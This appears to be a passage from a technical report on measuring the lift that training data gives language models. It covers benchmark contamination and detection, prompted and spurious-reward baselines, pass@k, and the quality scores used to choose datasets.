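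Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, replied that contamination alone cannot explain the gains. They got similar gains from random rewards with a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but not with a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test. However, they describe both the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, which weakens this evidence and fits poorly with Llama3.1-8B's 3.8% in the table. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on RL graders, treats the question as open. The completion results hold whatever caused those gains. A lift on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5 starting model needs support from a newer test.

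### What each check misses

The cheapest check looks for shared sequences of words. In the post-training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers take about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drop any training example that contains at least half of one item's phrases. This usually catches a copy with one number changed, but a paraphrase can avoid every phrase. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data:

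| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word overlap (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All the filters tested, together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Olmo team had already filtered its data once, so these are mostly duplicates which that filtering missed. The filters would probably do better on raw data.

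Embedding search finds more contamination. A model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the developer looks for training examples whose numbers are close to those of a test task. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of the pairs they scored above 0.8 for similarity were real duplicates, so deleting everything above that threshold would also discard useful data. Checking only the closest match misses many duplicates. They found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match, and for 76% when they checked the closest 100.

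A model can judge whether the two tasks in each candidate pair are equivalent. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At a 5.5% error rate, if errors are independent, a judge that reads 100 unrelated candidates for a test task has a 99.7% chance of flagging at least one. The finding that 76% of CodeForces problems have duplicates therefore depends heavily on the second, stronger judge that rechecked the flagged pairs.

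Release dates can rule out direct copying if the test's questions are themselves new and the dataset and starting model are both older. LiveCodeBench dates its problems so that developers can choose ones newer than their model, yet DeepCoder-Preview contains 89 of the 101 problems that Li and colleagues checked. A new benchmark also soon loses this protection. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for cases in which an agent stated rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0's hidden tests that its instructions didn't contain. Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 tasks and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 9. In one task, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests required of a four-part harmony. These ranges are fairly standard, so it may have guessed them, but guessing is less likely to explain the increase between versions.

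Tracing a dataset's ancestry can point to a leak without scanning millions of examples, even when someone has rewritten the text. It depends entirely on honest and complete documentation, which a buyer of private data may not get. It also doesn't show how much of the test set leaked. For example, DeepScaleR contains 79.5% of Omni-MATH, but Light-R1-SFTData, which descends from DeepScaleR, contains only 2.8%.

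When the training data is secret, a developer can only probe the model, and RL makes that harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that detectors could at first recognise leaks in SFT data, but that later RL hid the evidence while scores stayed inflated. For leaks during RL itself, *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors performed close to random guessing, and proposed a better one. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of leakage in the model's internal activity instead of its output. A clean result from an older detector is therefore weak evidence that a model trained with RL is uncontaminated.

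Evaluators who write new tests don't need to find the leak. Changing existing tasks is less expensive. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. That difference in difficulty matters less for lift, because the trained model and the control take the same test.

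The main weakness of fresh tests is that they are small. If 20% of outcomes change between the two models, a lift measured on 100 new tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is too large to reliably distinguish the 7.8-point lift reported in the worked example from the 2-point lift on the tasks that had not leaked.

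## Gains from format and elicitation rather than new skill

A model can score higher on new, uncontaminated tasks without learning anything about their subject. Training may have taught it to put the answer where the grader checks for it, write at the expected length, stop before the token limit or use the harness properly. Researchers say that training elicited a skill if the model already had it and training only made the model use it more reliably, which a better prompt can sometimes do too.

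Suppose a starting model scores 40 on the held-out tasks with a plain prompt. A better prompt, which explains the answer format and asks for step-by-step work, raises its score to 52. After training on the new data, it scores 58. The lift over the plain prompt is 18 points, but 12 of them needed no new data:

share of the gain available by prompting = (prompted − plain) / (trained − plain) = 12 / 18 = 67%

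The trained model should also get the better prompt. If its score then rises to 61, the lift is 9 points, and if it stays at 58, the lift is 6. Developers should put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each model and use the development set to choose both prompts.

The saved answers give another estimate of how much of a gain comes from format. If the grader can't read an answer, or the model never finishes it, the answer counts as wrong, so

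score = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

Suppose 70% of answers are readable before training and 60% of those are right, for a score of 42. After training, 95% are readable and 62% of those are right, for a score of 58.9. If the readable share had risen to 95% but accuracy had stayed at 60%, the model would have scored 57, so format accounts for about 15 points of the 16.9-point gain. The split is approximate because models often fail to finish the hardest tasks, where their accuracy would have been lower even if they had finished.

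### Prompted baselines

Very small changes to a prompt can match the gain from RL. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a model's answer and let the model write the rest. Starting the answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with RL. On Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

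The researchers found these openings without an answer key. For each model, they listed 20 likely openings, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with every opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

The words work because of the text that follows them in the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a midtraining mix and retrained the model, answers starting with "Chicken" were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix. RL had a similar effect to setting the opening by hand, since it raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65.

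Training has more to add on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. RL raised its score from 10.0% to 19.3%, while forcing it to begin with "Alright" raised it only to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The researchers then replaced the base model's next token with the RL model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed (about 4% of positions). This raised the score to 18.4%, so most of the gain came from a small number of token choices later in the solution. This method can't replace training, because it needs the trained model.

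Sampling methods show the same contrast between easy and hard tests. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from base models in a way that favours answers with a high overall probability under the model. They reported results close to those of RL, and sometimes better, on tests including MATH-500. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the method, it added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL still led on MATH-500 by about 8 points or more.

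A prompted baseline can also include solved examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that examples with longer solutions generally raised base models' MATH-500 scores. On harder problems, however, the examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out.

### Understated baselines

Papers often measure gains from a starting score that is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers with the model developers' figures and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so much lower that the real improvement was unclear, and in several cases the trained model scored below what the starting model achieved when tested properly. Likely causes include unsuitable prompts, failure to extract correct answers, poor sampling temperatures and short output limits.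 Some of the higher figures came from prompts with solved examples, so the comparison is uneven. Still, training that adds a new skill should improve scores more than a few examples in a prompt do.

Evaluation settings vary enough to produce such differences. Hochlehnert and colleagues list two RL models whose developers tested them on AIME 2024. One had a single attempt per problem and a limit of 3,000 tokens, and the other had 32 attempts and a limit of 32,768 tokens, so neither score is a suitable baseline for the other.

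The choice of prompt can create an apparent gain. A chat template uses markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply, and base models may never have trained with one. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 score of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RL with the template then raised the score to roughly what the model had achieved before RL without a template. Measured from the lower score, this looks like a large improvement in mathematics.

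### Spurious Rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the reward had nothing to do with correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model on a set of maths problems using GRPO, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
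| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

With Qwen, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards usually gave little improvement or lowered the score. Qwen's gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

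Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more, though with correct rewards the share later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

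To test whether the code was responsible, the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15.0 points, about half the gain from correct rewards, to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they rewarded only responses that put the answer in the required box and contained no Python, and the gain from format rewards disappeared. Correct rewards still helped under the same restriction, so they must have taught or elicited something else.

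### Why random rewards can help

Rewards assigned by coin toss favour no answer on average, so any consistent change in the model's answers must come from the training method or the model itself. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability relative to its current value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping could therefore strengthen behaviours that are already common. When they removed it, random rewards gave no reliable gain.

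Chen and colleagues found the opposite on the same model: scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, which they calculate is too few to matter much. They propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of 16 attempts are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(16 − n)/16, or 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given. The formula helps explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

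The newest experiments suggest that the state of the model matters more than either account allows. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same attempts with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated maths problems. When the attempts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Wu and colleagues favour remembered answers as the explanation for Qwen's gains, but remembered answers can't fully explain the improvement here because the test problems were new.

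In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no mathematics to learn from, so the model must have become better at using what it already knew.

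### Sham rewards as a control

A developer can repeat an RL run with the same tasks, settings and number of steps, but reward attempts at random or reward any answer in the right format. The original run's lift over this control run is the part that depends on correct grading. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the original run scores 7.7 points higher than the random-reward run and 15.3 points higher than the format-reward run, compared with 29.1 points higher than the starting model.

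One random-reward run is not enough for a control, because results vary so much between runs. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 checkpoint on attempts from the earlier one, the best of 16 runs gained 66.5 points, but the average gain was 4.5, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. A developer whose only control was the best run would wrongly conclude that the real grader was useless.

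Running the sham only on a small model to save compute is also risky. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, so a small sham run may understate what elicitation could do for a large model. They recommend testing several model families with different pretraining data, since many papers had drawn conclusions from Qwen alone. Testing a second family helps show whether a gain is specific to the first, but a gain on both could still come from elicitation, so the sham run is still needed.

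For SFT, the nearest equivalent is a control model trained on examples with the same layout and length but from an unrelated subject. If the control gains as much as the model trained on the new data, the subject matter probably contributed little.

### Training both models for the test

A model can also practise the type of task in a test without seeing any of its questions. For example, training on a dataset of 5,000 multiple-choice questions could raise its scores on any multiple-choice test. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called this "training on the test task" and showed that it confounds comparisons, because a weaker model may score higher if it has had more practice. This is different from contamination, and removing copied questions doesn't fix it.

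Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same preparation before testing it. They fine-tune each model on the benchmark's own training questions, choose the best checkpoint on a validation set, and then run the test. They did this for 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

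The researchers measured how well the benchmarks agreed on model rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. After preparation, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in preparation. However, the researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have made the agreement look somewhat better.

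The method can be adapted to measure lift. Suppose a control model scores 50 on a benchmark and a model trained on the new data scores 60. After the developer fine-tunes both on the benchmark's training questions, they score 61 and 62. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, so nine points came from preparation that the benchmark's own training set could have supplied. This use needs testing because the study compared different models rather than different datasets. It also requires a benchmark with plenty of training questions, and many agent benchmarks have none.

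### Success in many attempts

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can help distinguish new solutions from more reliable use of old ones. Suppose a base model solves a task in 2% of attempts. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If RL raises the solve rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points but pass@256 barely changes. If RL had taught the model to solve tasks it could never solve before, pass@256 would rise too.

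Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base and RL-trained models in this way and found that the base models caught up when k was large. According to Mehta and colleagues, the paper argues that RL mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce.

Several later results support them. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary RL newly solved 5.4% of problems but no longer solved 6.3% that the base model could solve. In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the RL model solved 40% of the problems with 16 attempts, and the base model solved 30%. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 61.4%, but the base model with a few borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. RL had apparently removed some useful variety. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that RL changes what models write more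 than how they represent arithmetic errors.

The main reply is that a falling pass@256 can hide new skills. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves. It found that after RL, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a 0.2% solve rate fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time. Stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

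With RL, a model can also learn to solve tasks it has never solved if the training set includes easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that training on a hard graph-search task alone produced no improvement because no attempt earned a reward. Adding easier versions of the task eventually let the model solve the hard one, with no change to the RL method.

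*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem in about 0.013% of attempts (0.8⁴⁰). Even with 256 attempts, it has only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. If RL raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the solve rate rises to 13%, which puts the problem within reach even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

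Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that studies which also examine the reasoning tend to be more favourable to RL. At small k, a gain can come from finding existing solutions more often. For example, raising the solve rate on a problem from 1% to 5% would increase pass@32 from 28% to 81%. *Olmo 3* cites higher scores with up to 32 attempts as evidence that training on preferred and rejected answers expanded what its model could solve, but those gains could have the same cause.

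### Paying for elicitation

A buyer may not care whether training taught a new skill or made an old one reliable. A model asked to fix a bug usually gets one attempt, and a correct solution that appears once in 50 attempts is of little use unless something can identify it. Training that mainly teaches a model to finish work it already knows how to do, as Mehta and colleagues think theirs did, can therefore be worth buying.

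The price of training data should reflect the gain that a better prompt can't produce. If the data in the opening example cost $400,000, each point of gain cost about $22,000 measured from the plain prompt but about $67,000 measured from the better one. For a coding agent, the better prompt might include instructions to list every requirement, run the existing tests and check the result before stopping.

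Prompting and repeated attempts also cost money. At $2 per million tokens, adding 3,000 tokens to every prompt would cost $60,000 over ten million requests. With a reliable grader, a model that solves a task 30% of the time can reach 83% in five attempts, using up to five times the compute. Training may also reduce compute, as it did for Surge AI's model, which finished tasks in fewer steps. A buyer with few requests and good automatic tests may therefore do better with prompts and retries, while one with millions of requests and no way to check the answers has more reason to pay for training.

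## How well cheaper quality scores predict lift

Quality scores let a developer rank datasets without a full training run on each one. One of the better scores takes about five minutes per dataset, so a developer with 50 candidates could score them all in an afternoon and then train on only the five highest-scoring ones.

Some scores apply to a whole dataset, which suits a developer deciding what to buy. Others apply to single examples, which suits a developer selecting the most useful part of a large pool they already have. Averaging the example scores gives a score for the dataset, but Zeng and colleagues warn that such averages are unreliable for choosing between datasets.

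### What the scores measure

| Family | How a developer computes the score |
|---|---|
| Judging model | A language model, or a smaller model trained on such ratings, rates each example for clarity, correctness or educational value |
| Reward model | A model trained on preferences between answers scores each response |
| Perplexity | A language model measures how hard each response is to predict |
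| Length and diversity | A program counts tokens, or measures how much the words or meanings vary |
| Distance to a target | A program compares the dataset with one that suits the task |
| Gradient similarity | A program compares how the data and the target task would each change the model's weights |

Judging models can rate the prompt alone or the prompt and response together. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes Deita-Quality as rating them together, with attention to whether the response is clear, correct and useful.

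Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gives to each token of the response. If every token gets a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. It isn't obvious whether high or low is better, because a response can be hard to predict when it teaches something new and also when it is garbled. *DeGMatch* (2026), which proposes a way of selecting reasoning data, includes a baseline that picks the examples the model finds hardest to predict. A related score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), tries to separate the difficulty of the task from the oddness of the text:

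IFD = loss on the response given the prompt / loss on the response alone

If adding the prompt lowers the loss, the average error per token, from 2.0 to 1.0, IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means the prompt barely lowers the loss, and such an example is classed under this method as difficult and therefore useful.

Diversity scores range from counts of distinct words to the Vendi Score, which compares every pair of examples to estimate how many different ones the dataset contains, so a thousand copies of one example would count as one.

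### Distance to a target dataset

Liang and colleagues built the distance score in *DataPrep-Bench* on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two collections lie. An embedding model first turns each example into a list of 4,096 numbers. The similarity of two examples x and y is then

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists and σ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical examples have a similarity of 1. For a candidate dataset A and a target dataset B,

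MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

The squared MMD is the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between A and B. Suppose the averages within the two datasets are 0.60 and 0.62. If the average between them is 0.55, MMD is √0.12, or 0.35. If it is 0.45, MMD is √0.32, or 0.57. The quality score is negative MMD, so the closer dataset scores higher.

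The method compares candidates with a target dataset instead of the test, because using the test itself would let test tasks influence the choice of training data. Liang and colleagues used an established public dataset as the target for each domain. Their maths target, ODA-Math-460k, comes from *Closing the Data Loop*, which used *OpenDataArena*'s results to build better training data. A high maths score therefore means that a candidate resembles data already built to work well, and a developer needs such a dataset before using the method. The score is also a weak measure of correctness, because a copy of the target dataset with every final answer changed would probably have almost the same embeddings.

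### Gradient similarity

A gradient is the direction in which a change to the model's weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used gradients to estimate whether training on one example would help with another. After one step on training example z at learning rate η, the loss on target example t changes by about

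change in loss on t ≈ −η × (gradient of z · gradient of t)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, it is positive and the loss on the target falls.

To apply this to a pool of about 270,000 examples, Xia and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a model on a random 5% of the pool. They calculated a gradient for every example at each saved checkpoint, compressed it to 8,192 numbers, and compared it with the average gradient of a few examples of the target task. They then trained on the highest-scoring 5%, which often gave better results than training on the whole pool.

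The dot product of an example's gradient and the target gradient favours short examples, because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be smaller for long responses. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), a short example has gradient (2, 0), and a long one has (0.5, 0.5). The short example scores 2 and the long one scores 1, although the long one's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the target. Xia and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' magnitudes and gives the short example 0.71 and the long one 1.

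Scoring each dataset separately still rewards duplicates, the problem that Zeng and colleagues illustrated with two identical datasets. Their solution gives each dataset i a weight wᵢ and chooses all the weights together to minimise

½ × Σ wᵢ wⱼ Kᵢⱼ − λ × Σ wᵢ βᵢ

βᵢ measures how well dataset i matches the target, Kᵢⱼ measures how much datasets i and j resemble each other, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first sum runs over every pair of datasets, so putting weight on two similar ones incurs a penalty. A limit on the total size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, and a negative weight marks a dataset that the method expects to do harm. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum in which a solver could get stuck.

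The researchers checked the scores against real training. They fine-tuned a model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible sets of three languages from a group of eight, and measured how much each set reduced the loss on unseen Danish text.

| Score | Rank correlation with the real reduction | Top ten sets it identified |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | −0.17 | 0 |
| One gradient step, with the redundancy penalty | −0.13 | 2 |
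| Weight change after fine-tuning on each language | 0.18 | 2 |
| Weight change, with the redundancy penalty | 0.40 | 4 |

Guessing would identify about two of the top ten, so the simplest gradient score did no better than guessing. The only gradient score with a statistically significant correlation requires some fine-tuning on every dataset. Its p-value of 0.003 overstates the evidence because the 56 sets are not independent, with each language appearing in 21 of them.

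The benefit on benchmarks was also small. With Danish as the target, the best result from any method was 46.24 and the best from random choice was 46.15. In an RL experiment on maths problems in Thai, the redundancy penalty helped more, with a best score of 41.6 against 38.4 for random choice. The difference is eight questions on a 250-question test, and each figure is the best of five runs.

### Eighteen scores in six domains

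Few studies have compared many scores on the same datasets. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on public datasets and calculated the Pearson correlation between each of 18 quality scores and the trained models' benchmark results. They left out gradient methods because of the compute they require. Unlike a rank correlation, Pearson correlation reflects the size of the gaps between datasets as well as their order. All the datasets in a comparison share a starting model, so a score's correlation with lift over that model is the same as its correlation with the final result.

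The distance score ranked first or tied for first in four of the six domains and was the only score to average above 0.70 in maths, science and medicine.

| Domain | Datasets on topic | Datasets off topic | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Science | 2 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Medicine | 1 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

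Much of this may only reflect the datasets' topics. Suppose models trained on the three maths datasets average 40 on the maths tests and models trained on the other seven average 30, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. A score of 1 for maths datasets and 0 for the rest would have a correlation of 0.84 with these results but would not help anyone choose among the three maths datasets. A buyer comparing suppliers of maths data needs the correlation within that group, and three datasets are too few to estimate it.

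The pools are small even for the broader question. With eight datasets, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the correlation of 0.73 for Qwen in medicine has a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.95.

No score was a good general guide in finance and law. Superfiltering, which uses a small model's loss to choose data for a larger one, did best in finance but was nearly useless in maths and science. The distance score's correlation in finance had a different sign on Qwen than on the other two models. Liang and colleagues blame embeddings that miss professional conventions, and pools in which one dataset was on topic and seven were not. But the medical pool had the same split. Perhaps finance data did not reliably improve finance scores, as happened on Qwen with most of the data written from textbooks. In that case, a score that detects finance data could not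 predict the results.

Measures of distance can also give conflicting results. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) examined whether the similarity between specialised data and general web text predicts the benefit of including the specialised data in pretraining. When the researchers varied the overlap artificially, using Japanese text, all the measures tracked the benefit closely. On real collections of music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, which collection was closest to the web text depended on the measure. Only the loss after fine-tuning put all three in the right order, which a random ordering would do one time in six.

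### Length, clarity and other surface features

*OpenDataArena* calculated rank correlations between dozens of features and its training results. The strongest positive correlation was for response length in maths, at 0.81, but the correlation for length was 0.40 across all domains and −0.29 in code. For a model's estimate of whether a prompt needs multi-step reasoning, the correlation was −0.69 in maths and 0.54 in code. Prompt clarity correlated negatively with results in maths, at −0.51. Scores that covered both the prompt and the response, such as correctness and completeness, generally had positive correlations.

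The team recommends encouraging long, explicit solutions. But in datasets with long responses, the solutions often come from stronger models that reason at length, and the benefit may come from the reasoning rather than the length. Separating the two effects requires changing the length while keeping the problems and answers the same.

Langner, Pihulski and colleagues came close to doing this in May 2026 (*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*). They took 22,571 problems in Polish and had a model rewrite only the reasoning, making one version concise, one childlike and vague, and one long. They fine-tuned two Polish models on each version and on the original.

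| Reasoning | Average length (tokens) | PLLuM-8B | Bielik-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 49.4 | 78.1 |
| Original | 2,613 | 51.3 | 79.2 |
| Concise | 399 | 46.3 | 69.9 |
| Childlike | 3,729 | 40.5 | 67.8 |
| Long | 9,930 | 34.9 | 77.1 |

The long version gave the 8B model its worst average, 16.4 points below the original. It gave the 11B model its best scores on the two reasoning tests, but not its best average. Length alone is therefore a poor predictor of lift. The training settings may have exaggerated the harm to the 8B model. They list a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the average long example exceeded 10,000, so if the software cut examples at the limit, many lost their final answers. However, the 11B model had the same limit.

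Langner and colleagues then compared nine features of the data with the results and found several correlations of 1.0. They conclude that such features can predict a dataset's usefulness before training. However, each correlation is based on only four datasets. Four items have 24 possible orders, so an unrelated feature has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the results perfectly, and even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Six of the 108 correlations in the main comparison equal 1.0, when four or five would be expected even if none of the features were related to the results.

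One of the six correlations is between redundancy, measured by how much a file shrinks when compressed, and the 11B model's score on a hard English reasoning test. Three of the four datasets have nearly the same redundancy, from 0.622 to 0.629. The two lowest test scores, 26.6% and 26.4%, differ by about two answers out of 900. If that difference had been reversed, the correlation would have been 0.8.

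Necula and colleagues avoided this weakness in October by comparing groups of examples from the same dataset that were low, middle or high on a given feature and matched on total tokens. They tested four features on two datasets and two models, in 48 runs. Response ratio, the length of the response relative to the prompt, gave the most consistent results.

The researchers also checked whether other features were useful independently of response ratio. One was alignment, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. The high-alignment group did best on Natural Instructions, but the middle group did best on FLAN. Response ratio seems to explain both results, since about half of the examples with the highest ratios fell into the high-alignment group on Natural Instructions and into the middle group on FLAN. When the researchers removed those examples from FLAN, the middle group lost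 its advantage. Removing the best-aligned examples instead hardly changed the results for response ratio.

The finding may partly reflect the number of response tokens in each group. The model learns mainly from these tokens, and a million tokens of data contain 750,000 of them when responses are three times as long as prompts, but only 250,000 when prompts are three times as long as responses. Comparing groups with equal numbers of response tokens would show whether the ratio itself matters. The study also used only one seed and measured success mostly by how well the models predicted unseen responses. When a judging model rated the trained models' own answers, the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

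### Random selection as a baseline

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared selection methods with random samples of the same size. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and again from a pool of 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table shows the average over the tasks.

| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
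|---|---|---|
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 44.2 | not run |
| Embedding similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embedding similarity (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity inside the model (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection, and even worse with the larger pool. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one. If a score rates some kinds of bad example highly, a larger pool contains more of them, and they can fill more of the top 10,000. Examples with the highest perplexity, for instance, may include a lot of broken text.

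Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the small pool, the model trained on data chosen by IFD scored 45.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, compared with 33.2 for the model trained on the balanced random sample. A developer who tested only chat would have thought IFD an excellent way to choose data. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the IFD model scored 57.9 and the random-sample model scored 80.6.

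RDS+ improved with the larger pool, which contained more examples that resembled the target task. On the school maths test GSM8K, its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9, while random selection scored about 17. RDS+ compares examples using the internal activations of the model that the developer plans to train, and selects those most similar to a few samples of the target task. The comparison therefore favours it over random selection, perplexity and IFD, which don't use such samples. A developer who has them should use them, but the result doesn't show that RDS+ can identify good data in general. Each figure, apart from the random baselines, comes from a single run.

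In other studies, too, beating random selection was hard. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tried scores that need no outside model on two pools of about a million examples or more, and nearly all struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. Selecting by length was a consistent exception, and variety mattered more than quality. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its new method beat the best existing method by 1% to 3%. These gains are relative, so at a score of 50 they amount to 0.5 to 1.5 points, which a change of random seed can also produce.

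Scoring a large pool is also less cheap than it sounds. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as much compute per token as reading. If all examples are the same length, reading 5.8 million of them once takes about 97 times as much compute as two training passes over 10,000:

(5,800,000 × 1) / (10,000 × 2 × 3) ≈ 97

Scoring takes only about 39% as much compute as training when a developer selects 2.5 million examples. Counting the compute for scoring and training, RDS+ beat random selection by an average of two points when selecting hundreds of thousands of examples or more. LESS needs several gradients for every example, which took too much compute for the researchers to run it on the large pool.

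### Screening candidates and checking a score

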